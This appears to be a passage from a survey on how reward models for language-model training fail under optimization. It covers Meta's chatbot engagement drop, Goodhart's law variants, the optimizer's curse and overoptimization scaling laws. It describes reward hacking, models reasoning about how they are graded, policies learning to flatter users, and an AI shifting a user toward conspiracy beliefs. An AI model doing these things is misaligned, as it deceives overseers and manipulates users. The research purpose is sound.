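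*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta collected labels for a chatbot in weekly batches, more than a million comparisons in all, and trained five successive RLHF versions. The team gathered new comparisons from the latest model before each round because reward model accuracy "can quickly degrade" on outputs of a new kind. Anthropic had described a similar weekly cycle in 2022. Meta's annotators also recorded how strongly they preferred the reply they chose. On the helpfulness data, the helpfulness reward model agreed with their choice 80.7% of the time when they called it "significantly better" but only 54.7% when they called it "negligibly better" or were unsure. The share of these near-ties grew as the chatbot improved, so a reward model's accuracy could fall from one batch to the next even if it handled the new outputs as well as the old ones.

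Near-ties can't fully explain the 2024 figures. If most of the later static labels had been close to coin tosses, retraining could not have raised accuracy on them to over 70%. This assumes that the team kept the test pairs out of training, which Nie and colleagues do not state. But pairs can also be harder because the replies differ in subtle ways that matter to people and that the reward model could not have learned from the earlier labels. The table doesn't show how much of the drop came from these subtle differences and how much from unfamiliar kinds of reply, because both may have changed with every batch. Separating the two effects would require pairs from an old policy and pairs from a new one that people find equally hard to choose between.

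The sudden drop could also have come from how the team created pairs, which was partly by sampling from a pool of models and partly by having a model rewrite replies. If people mostly preferred one model's replies in the September batch, a reward model could have done well there by recognizing that model's style. This would have helped it little when the next batch paired different models. The explanation would also fit the team's remark that each batch seems to contain "relatively distinct preference patterns", but nobody has tested it.

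Accuracy on single labels can also understate what a reward model has learned. In a separate experiment, three annotators judged each pair. Training on these labels raised a reward model's accuracy only from 59.0% to 60.2% on one randomly chosen label per pair, but from 66.8% to 71.0% on pairs where all three annotators agreed. So a score of 57% on a new batch may be partly due to noisy labels. Noise explains a score of 50% less well, because retrained models reached 63–67% on the same interactive batches.

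### Version 12

The team had another way to check whether its reward models were still working. Before releasing a new version, it calculated the win rate, which is how often the reward model scored the new version's reply higher than the old version's for the same prompt. It then ran a seven-day test in which some randomly chosen users got the new version and others kept the old one. The team measured engagement breadth, roughly the share of days on which a user was active, and engagement depth, the amount of activity among users who were active at all.

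Successful versions usually had a win rate between 50% and 65%. Version 12 reached 70.7% on user traffic, the highest so far, but only 43.7% on internal traffic, which came from conversations with staff and contractors. In the test with users, engagement depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed (+0.05%). The previous version had raised depth by 18.2%.

Nie and colleagues conclude that they optimized the policy too hard against a reward model fitted to user traffic, and that the policy moved to replies that the reward model scored unreliably. Optimization itself caused this shift, because it favors outputs that the reward model overrates, for reasons given in the next section.

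The team then set a limit. The win rate should stay below 65%, with 60% as the target, and a large difference between the two kinds of traffic should count as a warning. Versions 13 to 15 kept to the limit, and engagement rose again. This is a sensible precaution, but it rests on a single failure. The team also changed other things after version 12. It adjusted the annotation guidelines and the training data to reduce emojis, which had become much more common in versions 11 and 12, so the limit may not deserve all the credit for the recovery. (Telling annotators to think differently about emojis is, incidentally, a deliberate change in p(label | prompt, outputs).)

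Old prompts also caused problems. The team trained two copies of the same model, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and one on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In a test with users, the copy trained on recent conversations had 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more breadth. The team also ran an experiment in which they removed all emojis from the replies before the reward model scored them, so that it could not reward them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The team concluded that the policy was copying the style of the earlier conversation turns in the prompts.

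The reward model can also distort the choice of training prompts. The team first considered using the prompts with the lowest average scores, assuming these were the hardest. But long conversations got lower scores for reasons unrelated to difficulty, so this method would have included four times too many role-playing and romantic conversations.

Engagement, treated so far as the true goal, is itself a proxy. People can spend more time with a chatbot without concluding, on reflection, that the time was well spent. The team had a similar problem when it trained models to predict users' reactions. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the character was thanking them or saying good night, so a policy optimized for thumbs-up could learn to flatter them. The team decided not to use these predictions as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. The fall in engagement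 after version 12 is good evidence that the reward model had stopped predicting engagement, but it doesn't show whether the more successful versions were better for the people using them.

### When the same people produce different scores

The problems with new outputs described so far arise because the labels did not cover those outputs. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) prove in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model's score can depend on which outputs people compared, even with unlimited labels and unchanging preferences.

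A Bradley–Terry model has to describe each output with one number, so the best-fitting scores can depend on which policy produced the pairs. With unlimited labels, these scores give each output the correct average probability of beating the policy's other outputs, but not necessarily the correct probability for each pair. If they are wrong about some pair, the best-fitting scores are different for some other policy that produces the same outputs in different proportions.

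The clearest example is a cycle, in which most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. This can happen even when each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose one rater ranks the outputs A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Voting theorists call this Condorcet's paradox.

Suppose each of these preferences holds 70% of the time. If the policy produces all three outputs equally often, each output wins 70% of its comparisons with one alternative and 30% with the other, for an average of 50%. The reward model therefore gives all three the same score and predicts an even split for every pair, when the actual split is 70 to 30.

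Now suppose the policy rarely produces C. Nearly all the useful comparisons are between A and B, and A wins 70% of them, so the model scores A about 0.85 above B. (If C makes up 1% of outputs, the gap is 0.82.) C beats A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, which averages 50%, so C's score ends up halfway between theirs. These are the scores for three policies, shifted so that they average zero:

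| What the policy produces | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B and C equally often | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mostly A and B | 0.42 | −0.42 | 0 |
| Mostly A and C | −0.42 | 0 | 0.42 |

When most responses are A or B, the reward model predicts that people will choose C over A 40% of the time, but they actually do so 70% of the time. Optimization makes A more common because A has the highest score. If C then also becomes more common and B disappears, new labels produce the scores in the last row, where C ranks highest. The model now predicts that people prefer B to A 60% of the time, although they still prefer A to B 70% of the time. If developers keep optimizing and collecting new labels, the policy can cycle indefinitely.

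The effect is easy to see in a cycle, but it can also occur without one. If people choose A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, the two score gaps add up to 1.69, and the formula implies that they choose A over C 84% of the time. If they actually do so 75% of the time, no set of scores fits all three pairs, and the best-fitting scores depend on how often each pair appears in the data.

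Munos and colleagues propose a model that takes two outputs together and predicts which one people will prefer. Such a model doesn't need to give each output a single score, so with unlimited data and a good enough network, its predictions would not depend on the policy. With limited data, it can still be wrong about unfamiliar outputs. Meta's team trained both this kind of model and an ordinary one but reported accuracy by date only for the ordinary one, so the results don't show whether dependence on the policy contributed to the drop.

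### Evidence that people's standards change

It seems obvious that people's standards change over time, but the change is hard to measure. The direct method is to have people label an old set of pairs again under the original instructions, but some labels will differ even if their standards haven't changed. In the small study of ChatGPT users described earlier, participants repeated their choice only 68% of the time after three days. If people relabelled a set of pairs after five years and 64% of the labels matched, that would be only four percentage points lower than the three-day figure. It would not show that 36% of their preferences had changed.

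Some of the reversals also have nothing to do with preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 9% of the inconsistent ratings they examined as measurement artifacts, meaning that the rater seemed confused about the task. One person rated the same reply, which merely repeated the prompt, 47 the first time and 1 the second. On questions involving values, most inconsistencies came from opinions people formed on the spot. Someone comparing labels from two different years could easily mistake these inconsistencies for a change of values.

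The most relevant measurements cover weeks rather than years. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared chatbots that sought a personal relationship with the user with chatbots that avoided one. People rated the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 percentage points more engaging in the first conversation, but this appeal declined over a month of use. The researchers conclude that the kind of short-term preferences developers use for training overestimate how much people will approve of such behavior in the long run. Here p(label | prompt, outputs) itself changed, because people got used to the outputs. A reward model trained on first impressions would keep rewarding the behavior after its appeal had faded. A seven-day test like Meta's might also end too early to detect the decline.

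AI systems can also change what people want. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. They made that choice right after the conversation, so the experiments can't show that the effect lasts. The choice was also about whom to talk to, which is quite different from labeling two outputs.

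Researchers developing methods to handle changing standards have mostly had to simulate the change. Son and colleagues add time to the Bradley–Terry formula, so that an output's score depends on the date as well as the prompt. They give older labels less weight in training by multiplying the loss by γ for each step back in time. With γ = 0.9, a label ten steps older than the newest one counts for about a third as much. To create test data, they labelled pairs with one existing reward model for the earlier period and another for the later period, or used the opinions of different groups of people. Their method beat ordinary training on this data, but the data doesn't measure how fast real preferences change, so it is little help in choosing γ. In Meta's static-chat data, where the old labels remained useful and did not seem to conflict with the new ones, discounting them might not have helped.

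There is therefore little evidence that people's standards change, especially over the years a dataset may stay in use. None of these studies had people relabel a preference dataset several years later and compared the result with how consistently they label over a few days.

Even with good measurements of people's latest preferences, it would not be obvious that a reward model should follow them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines this question mathematically, with invented examples instead of data. In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he doesn't want to see. The first one scores −100 points by his original standards, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and by his new standards each further one scores 100 points. If the system is rewarded according to Bob's preferences at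 each moment, its best strategy over more than two steps is to convert him.

A fixed reward model avoids this incentive because it keeps using the preferences Bob had when he gave his labels. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist then, the best strategy is to show him conspiracy theories forever, so that he never has the chance to change his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They compare eight ways of deciding which of Bob's preferences should count, the earlier or the later ones, and find that each either encourages undesirable influence or is so cautious that in many situations the best action is to do nothing.

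## Why optimization selects a reward model's errors

Version 12 of Meta's chat characters won more of the reward model's comparisons on user traffic than any version before it, yet engagement fell. Nobody had trained the policy to fool the reward model. A fairly simple argument explains why optimization tends to produce outputs that a reward model overrates. It has three premises:

1. The reward model overrates some outputs.
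2. Its largest errors tend to be on kinds of output that the labels barely cover.
3. Optimization makes high-scoring outputs more common, whatever the reason for their high scores.

An output can score highly because it is good, because the reward model overrates it, or both. Choosing outputs by score therefore picks overrated ones more often than choosing at random would. If the largest errors are on outputs unlike the labeled ones, the policy will also tend to drift towards outputs that the labels provide little information about.

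The policy does not need to want a high score, or to represent the fact that a reward model exists. In best-of-n sampling its parameters never change, and it can write all n outputs before the reward model scores any of them. The overrated outputs get through because the system sorts by score. In reinforcement learning, an overrated output turns up by chance, earns a high reward and becomes more probable, and this repeats over many rounds. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article about much more powerful AI systems, makes the same point: a system that neutrally searches for high scores will find places where the score is too high, with no ill will towards the people who defined it. (Some recent models do reason about how they are graded, which makes the search for errors more efficient.)

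### Objections to the premises

A reward model with a low average error can still produce a policy that does much worse than the best one available. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sufficiently low error rules this out, but also that for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions on which the policy can still do badly. It proves that similar problems persist when a penalty keeps the policy close to the reference.

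An average error weights each output by how often it appears in the test data. If the reward model overrates one output in a million by 10 points, this adds only 0.00001 to its average error. Optimization that can reach rarer outputs therefore requires a lower average error. *CriticHack* (2026) describes a reward model that judged robots from images. Its overall accuracy hid errors on the subset of cases that optimization made more common.

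The premise that errors are larger where labels are sparse is more open to dispute. Neural networks often generalize well to examples unlike those they were trained on, and some bad errors occur where labels are plentiful, as when every rater watches the same misleading video of a robot hand. The premise therefore describes only a tendency, though the judges that did worse on newer models' answers are evidence for it. The argument doesn't depend on this premise, since selection favours overrated outputs even if errors are equally large everywhere. Sparse labels make the problem worse by allowing bigger errors, and they are hard to avoid. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chasing the Tail* that excellent responses are rare among the starting policy's outputs, so developers who sample from that policy get few labels for the kind of output they want the trained policy to produce.

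A reward model could also err on the safe side by underrating unfamiliar outputs. *The reverse Goodhart problem* gives the example of someone who cares about everyone's total welfare but maximizes the welfare of the worst off. Their measure is more cautious than their goal, and pursuing it does not lead to the usual disappointment. A reward model that gave low scores to everything unfamiliar would be similarly cautious, and some proposed remedies try to build one. Ordinary training does not, because its loss has no term that lowers the scores of outputs outside the labelled pairs. If the errors go both ways, optimization selects outputs the model overrates and passes over those it underrates.

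As for the third premise, developers can limit how far the policy moves from the reference model by stopping training early or penalizing the movement. But the penalty depends only on how much more probable an output has become, not on whether its score is right. If an excellent output and an overrated one have the same score and were equally rare under the reference model, the penalty treats them the same.

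Optimization can still improve outputs, because an overrated output can be better than what the policy produced before. Whether true quality rises or falls depends on the kind of error, as two examples with invented numbers show.

### The best of 1,000 noisy scores

Suppose each output has a true value v and a score r = v + e, where the error e is independent of v. Suppose also that v and e are both normally distributed across the reference policy's outputs, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41.

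The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24. The scores have a standard deviation of 1.41, so the highest of 1,000 scores averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. Since v and e vary equally, each accounts for half of a given score on average. The chosen output therefore has an expected true value of about 2.3, and the other 2.3 is error.

| Outputs sampled | Expected score of the chosen output | Expected true value | Expected true value if one could select on it directly |
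| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

An output with a true value of 2.3 is better than about 99% of the policy's ordinary outputs. Choosing the output with the highest score is still the best option when only the scores are available. But a developer who treats the scores as true values will expect twice the improvement they get.

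Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder is often someone who overestimated the item's value. If three options are equally good and their estimates differ only by chance, the average disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the error. For thirty such options, *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives about two standard deviations.

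The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, because the option with the highest estimate is then often the best one. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) found that it shrinks more slowly than they had first reported. When the true values are spaced one standard deviation of the error apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first reported, and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. At a spacing of three standard deviations, the average disappointment is 0.07.

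Smith and Winkler correct each estimate with Bayes' rule, moving it towards the value expected beforehand, and moving it further when the estimate is noisier. In the example above, this halves every score. The adjusted scores are right on average, but their order is unchanged, so best-of-n still picks the same output.

The adjustment changes the choice only when some scores are noisier than others. *Goodhart's Curse* describes a choice among ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. The other five lose $20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. All the estimates are unbiased, but about 90% of the time the highest one belongs to an action that loses money.

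Something similar can happen with a reward model that is noisier on unfamiliar outputs. Suppose true values are standard normal as before, and the error has a standard deviation of 0.5 on 99% of outputs and 3 on the unfamiliar 1%. About ten of every 1,000 samples will be unfamiliar, and one of those ten will get the highest score about 70% of the time. The expected true value of the highest-scoring output is about 1.9 for best-of-100, 1.25 for best-of-1,000 and 0.8 for best-of-10,000. So beyond some point, more optimization makes the outputs worse, even though the reward model is no more likely to overrate an output than to underrate it.

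A Bayesian adjustment would prevent this by dividing the familiar outputs' scores by 1.25 and the unfamiliar ones' by 10. To do that, developers need to know which outputs are unfamiliar and how large the errors on them are. *Goodhart's Curse* argues that if they get this wrong, optimization will favour the outputs whose errors they underestimated. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves more generally that whether extreme optimization is useless or harmful depends on how common very large errors are.

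The number of labels limits the gain as well. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model optimization as a choice among outputs whose true values are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. They prove that

gain in true value ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL divergence from the reference policy, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons cover at most 2M outputs, and for any other output the best guess is that it has average value. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the reference cannot raise this ceiling. More labels do raise it, but very slowly. To double it, 2pM would have to go from 1,000 to about a trillion.

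In this model, a label about one output contains no information about similar outputs. Aouad and colleagues report that gains in their experiments grew with the square root of the logarithm of M, much as the theory predicts, even though real reward models do generalize between similar outputs, which could have made the formula too pessimistic.

### A straight line through the labelled lengths

In the noise example, the score was informative about true value at every level. The second example has no noise, but the relationship between score and true value no longer holds outside the range of the labels.

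Suppose only length matters for a summary. Let x be its length in hundreds of words and let its true value be

v(x) = x − x²/8

Longer summaries are better up to 400 words, because they leave out less. After that they get worse, and at 800 words a summary is worth no more than a blank page. Now suppose the labels cover only summaries of 50 to 200 words, and that the reward model is the straight line that agrees with the true value at both ends of this range:

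r(x) = 0.125 + 0.6875x

| Length in words | True value | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 125 | 1.05 | 0.98 |
| 200 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 400 | 2.00 | 2.88 |
| 600 | 1.50 | 4.25 |
| 800 | 0.00 | 5.63 |
| 1,000 | −2.50 | 7.00 |

Between 50 and 200 words, the true value and the score both rise with length, so the reward model ranks every pair correctly. It is also nearly perfectly calibrated, because its score stays within about 0.07 of the true value. If people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, its predictions are off by less than two percentage points. The model would do very well on any test that uses held-out labels from the same range.

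If developers then optimize a policy against this score, the summaries improve as they grow to 400 words, then get worse as they grow further, while the score keeps rising. The reward model predicts that people will choose a 1,000-word summary over a 200-word one 99.6% of the time, but they would choose it about 2% of the time. Perfect accuracy on held-out labels does not limit how far the true value can fall. At 2,000 words, the score is 13.9 and the true value is −30.

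A neural network can represent curves, so it could in principle learn this one, but the labels contain very little evidence of it. Between 50 and 200 words, the line and the curve differ most when a 50-word summary is compared with a 125-word one. The line implies that people choose the longer summary 62.6% of the time, and the curve implies 64.2%. Distinguishing these percentages with reasonable confidence would take around 3,500 labels on that one comparison. Even then, the labels would only show that the relationship bends a little between 50 and 200 words. Many curves fit that range equally well but differ at 1,000 words.

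The example also depends on the true value curving downwards. If it were x + x²/8, the line through the endpoints would score a 1,000-word summary at 13 when its true value was 22.5, and optimization would turn out better than expected. But most things that people like in moderation, such as detail, caution or enthusiasm, become annoying in excess. A policy can also vary its outputs in many ways at once. If the reward model overrates some of these changes and underrates others, the policy raises its score most by making the overrated ones.

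### What a KL penalty does to rare outputs

Written out in full, the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty is

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is the best one, write the penalized objective in terms of the formula. For any policy, it equals β · log Z minus β times that policy's KL divergence from the policy in the formula. The first part is fixed and the divergence is never negative, so the best one can do is make it zero, by adopting the formula exactly.

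Since r = v + e, the multiplier exp(r/β) is the product of exp(v/β) and exp(e/β), so overrating an output raises its probability exactly as much as an equal gain in quality would. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) derives a similar result for a score that mixes true acceptability with a spurious feature. This kind of training always helps on average when the score contains only true acceptability, but if the score also includes a spurious feature, that feature's factor can come to dominate as β gets smaller.

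The exponential can make very rare outputs common. Suppose nearly all of the reference policy's outputs have a true value of 0 and a score of 0, but one in a million has a true value of −2 and a score of 3.

| β | Multiplier for the overrated outputs, exp(3/β) | Their share under the optimal policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 0.002% |
| 0.5 | 403 | 0.04% |
| 0.25 | 163,000 | 14% |
| 0.2 | 3.3 million | 77% |
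| 0.1 | 11 trillion | nearly 100% |

At β = 0.5 a developer would probably never see one of these outputs, but at β = 0.2 they make up most of what the policy writes. They become the majority when their advantage in score exceeds β · log(1/p), where p is their original probability. Here log(1/p) is 13.8, so this happens when β falls below about 0.22. Best-of-n limits this effect because it can multiply an output's probability by at most n. Best-of-1,000 would return one of these outputs about once in a thousand prompts.

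The formula describes the best possible policy, which training may not reach. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce outputs that the policy samples, and an output with a probability of one in a million may never come up. But the policy can gradually learn to produce overrated outputs if outputs a little like them already score a little higher than the rest.

The formula also gives the exact point at which average true quality starts to fall. As developers lower β, the average of any quantity changes in proportion to its covariance with the score, calculated over the policy's current outputs. This covariance is positive when higher-scoring outputs tend to have more of the quantity, so average true quality rises while higher-scoring outputs tend to be better and falls once they tend to be worse. The fall has certainly begun in the length example by the time all the summaries are over 400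 words, but it never happens in the example with equal noise.

The average error follows the same rule. The error's covariance with the score is the variance of the error plus its covariance with the true value. Overrating therefore increases with optimization unless the reward model underrates good outputs strongly enough to make this sum zero or negative, as the cautious kind of reward model described earlier does.

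Because the multiplier grows exponentially, errors at the top of the scale matter much more than errors at the bottom. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) stress in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* that a small prediction error on the reference policy's outputs does not by itself ensure a good policy, since the exponential can amplify mild errors where the score is high. Zhang and colleagues calculated the effect of a reward model ranking some outputs in reverse order. When the best outputs were reversed, the policy looked acceptable after light optimization, but its win rate collapsed after more. When the reward model ranked only the best 10% correctly and reversed the rest, the policy soon did almost as well as with a perfect reward model.

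This second result is encouraging, but it relies on a strong assumption. In Zhang and colleagues' calculation, the score depends only on true value, so two equally good outputs always get the same score. In the case where only the best 10% are in the right order, the reversed outputs never score above that 10%. The calculation therefore excludes rare bad outputs with very high scores, like the one in the table. A reward model has to keep bad outputs out of the top as well as rank the good ones correctly.

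### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. People now usually state his law more broadly, as the claim that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen.

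In the regressional variant, the measure is the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for noise, as in the best-of-1,000 example. Manheim and Garrabrant call this variant the most fundamental because it affects every inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says it seems the easiest to beat, since one can apply Bayes' rule. But the version with 1% noisy outputs is also regressional, and it shows that the variant is easy to beat only if one knows how noisy each score is.

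In the extremal variant, optimization pushes outputs into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. The length example is of this kind, and almost exactly fits the subtype that Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency. They describe a model that omits the higher powers of a polynomial because these are small in the observed range, and an optimizer that then moves to where they are large. In their other subtype, the relationship itself changes beyond some point, so even a model that fits the observed range perfectly would fail there. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between the regressional and extremal variants to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes extremal failures as harder to anticipate because the change can be sudden.

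The causal variant occurs when the measure and the goal are correlated but raising the measure does not raise the goal. Gao and colleagues again use length as the example. Suppose informative answers tend to be longer and better. A reward model may then learn to reward length, and a policy can make its answers longer without making them more informative.

This variant depends on the optimization method. Best-of-n picks among answers written by the reference policy, and the longer ones are more informative, at least within the usual range of lengths. The same is true of the optimal policy under a KL penalty if the score depends only on length, because answers of equal length keep their relative probabilities. But without the penalty, as in most of Gao and colleagues' experiments, padding an answer earns as much reward as adding information, and may be easier to learn.

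The adversarial variant involves another agent with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate it with a possibly apocryphal story from colonial India in which the British authorities paid for dead cobras and some people responded by breeding them. Gao and colleagues did not expect to see this variant in their 2022 experiments because their models were not capable enough, and they warned that the patterns they measured might not hold for models that are. Neither worked example is adversarial, since both involve only a score and a procedure that favours high scores.

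Real failures often combine several variants. A policy that writes longer and longer answers may be exploiting noise in the score, moving outside the range of answers that people labeled, and padding its text, all at the same time.

### Overfitting and badly written objectives

This failure differs from overfitting, in which a model fits accidental features of its training examples and then does worse on new examples of the same kind. Developers can detect overfitting by testing the reward model on held-out labels and reduce it by collecting more labels of the same kind. Neither works in the length example, because the line passes every test on summaries of 50 to 200 words, and more labels from that range would barely change it. If anything, the line underfits, which Manheim and Garrabrant name as a common cause of extremal failures in machine learning.

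The noise example is closer to overfitting. If the errors come from which labels the developers happened to collect, one could say that the policy overfits to the reward model. A second reward model, trained on separate labels and with independent errors, would score the chosen output at about 2.3 instead of 4.6, which would reveal the error. But in the length example, a second straight line fitted to other summaries of 50 to 200 words would have the same error as the first.

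A badly written objective is a different problem. Suppose the instructions told raters that longer is always better, and the reward model learned this perfectly. A 1,000-word summary would then deserve its high score under the developers' written standard, but that standard would be wrong. *Goodhart's Curse* distinguishes the system's current estimate of its target, the target its designers formally defined, and what people actually value. More data can bring the estimate closer to the defined target but cannot correct a mistake in how the target was defined.

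*Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a set of teaching exercises, shows how hard it can be to tell such problems apart from behaviour alone. In one exercise, an agent in a small simulated world is supposed to avoid pits, but the reward for falling into one is positive by mistake. With a reward of 20, jumping into the nearest pit is the best strategy, and the agent learned it in all ten runs. With a reward of 5, a better strategy exists, but the agent still went for the pits because it had not trained enough to find it. The exercise's designers at first mistook this second case for a badly specified reward.

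The cause is just as unclear when a policy writes 1,000-word summaries. To find it, developers could ask raters to compare a 1,000-word summary with a 200-word one under the original instructions. If the raters choose the short one, the reward model has mispredicted their choice. If they choose the long one and the developers still think it is worse, the problem is in the instructions or the raters' judgment, and a more accurate reward model would only reproduce it.

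## Measurements of how far a reward model can be optimized

How much optimization it takes before outputs get worse depends on how large the reward model's errors are and where they lie. Researchers have had to measure it, because it can't be predicted from the argument that optimization selects those errors.

### People judging heavily optimized summaries

In an early measurement with human judges, Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of policies against an earlier version of their final reward model, varying the coefficient on the KL penalty. Some policies stayed close to the reference policy, while one reached a KL divergence of 250 nats from it. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the ones the Reddit users had written themselves.

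Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, quality fell, and people chose the policy's summaries less often than the reward model predicted. Eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with human preferences.

The team's reward models did well on ordinary tests. When labelers made small edits to improve a summary, the largest reward model preferred the edited version 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of people. But when the edits also made the summary shorter, the model preferred the edited version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. The model therefore had a bias towards length that a policy could exploit.

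The reward models could still be optimized further than ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. When the team optimized ROUGE with best-of-n, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level.

Each point on such a curve requires many human comparisons. Measuring how the peak moves with the size of the reward model or the number of labels would take many such curves, so using human judges would be very expensive.

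### A large reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by using a reward model in place of human labellers. They treated the scores of InstructGPT's reward model, which has 6 billion parameters, as the truth. This "gold" reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always picking the output with the higher score. The researchers then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing.

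They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning. Because the gold model takes little compute to run, they could measure "true" quality at every stage. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1. As optimization continued, the gold score rose and then fell.

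Two formulas fit the gold score well. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, which behaves more like an ordinary distance than the divergence itself. The gain in gold score is then

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted separately for each method, and β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient. The researchers found the formulas by trial and error. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right at the very start of training, because its slope at d = 0 is infinite.

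The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at log d = α/β − 1. The last rows of this table use invented constants.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peak | d = α/2β | log d = α/β − 1 |
| Gain at the peak | α²/4β | βd |
| Point where the whole gain is lost | 4 times the KL of the peak | 7.4 times the KL of the peak |
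| Example constants | α = 1, β = 0.2 | α = 0.5, β = 0.15 |
| Peak in the example | 1.25 at 6.25 nats | 1.55 at 106 nats |
| Whole gain lost in the example | 25 nats | 786 nats |

In the best-of-n example, reaching the peak takes about 1,400 samples per prompt, but losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion. So best-of-n can easily go past the peak but would rarely make outputs worse than no optimization, while reinforcement learning has no such practical limit.

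The peak for reinforcement learning is also very sensitive to β. Lowering β from 0.15 to 0.12 would move the peak from 106 nats to 563. Someone who fits the formula to the early part of a training run could therefore badly misjudge when quality will start to fall.

### What the two constants measure

The constant α measures the early benefit of optimization. For best-of-n, α is the initial slope, and for reinforcement learning, α is the gain at a distance of 1 nat, where log d is zero. The constant β measures how quickly the benefit shrinks.

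Gao and colleagues relate α and β to two of the Goodhart variants. The proxy score grows roughly in proportion to d. If its slope is steeper than α, they interpret the difference as regressional Goodhart, which results from selecting for noise. They attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which the policy moves to outputs where the proxy no longer tracks quality.

A recent derivation gives the best-of-n formula some theoretical support and connects it to human ratings. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, consider the optimal policy under a KL penalty. They prove that for light optimization, the gain in human-rated quality is approximately A·√KL + B·KL. This is the best-of-n formula with α = A and β = −B. The first constant is

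A = √2 · (correlation between score and quality) · (standard deviation of quality)

In the earlier example where the score was half noise, the correlation is 0.71, so A is 1 and B is 0. For best-of-1,000, at 5.9 nats, the formula gives a gain of 2.4, close to the 2.3 calculated before. Because B is 0, quality never falls, which agrees with Gao and colleagues' view that simple noise can't explain the decline.

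Choi and colleagues tested the formula on existing collections of summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated. They estimated A and B from 30% of the items and predicted how average human ratings would change on the other 70% as they gave more weight to high-scoring items. The predictions were better with both constants than with A alone.

This is one of the few newer measurements based on human ratings, but it covers only the very beginning of the curve, up to 0.1 nats, which is about half the distance of best-of-2. It also did not involve training a policy. A separate experiment did train one, but the gain was only about half of what the idealized calculation gave at the same distance, and a reward model did the scoring instead of people.

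### Larger reward models and more labels

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, β fell steadily as the proxy grew. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fit proxies of every size. A larger proxy therefore gave the same gain at 1 nat, but the policy could be optimized further against it before quality fell.

More labels also helped, though α and β followed no clean pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not help, but training on four times as many did.

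Aouad and colleagues looked for the missing pattern with a similar setup and newer models. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, up to 300,000 comparisons, and best-of-8,192 sampling. For the smallest proxy, the square root of the logarithm, which their theory predicts, explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest gold score, compared with 57.1% for a straight line. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, and the square root fit clearly better only for the larger proxies.

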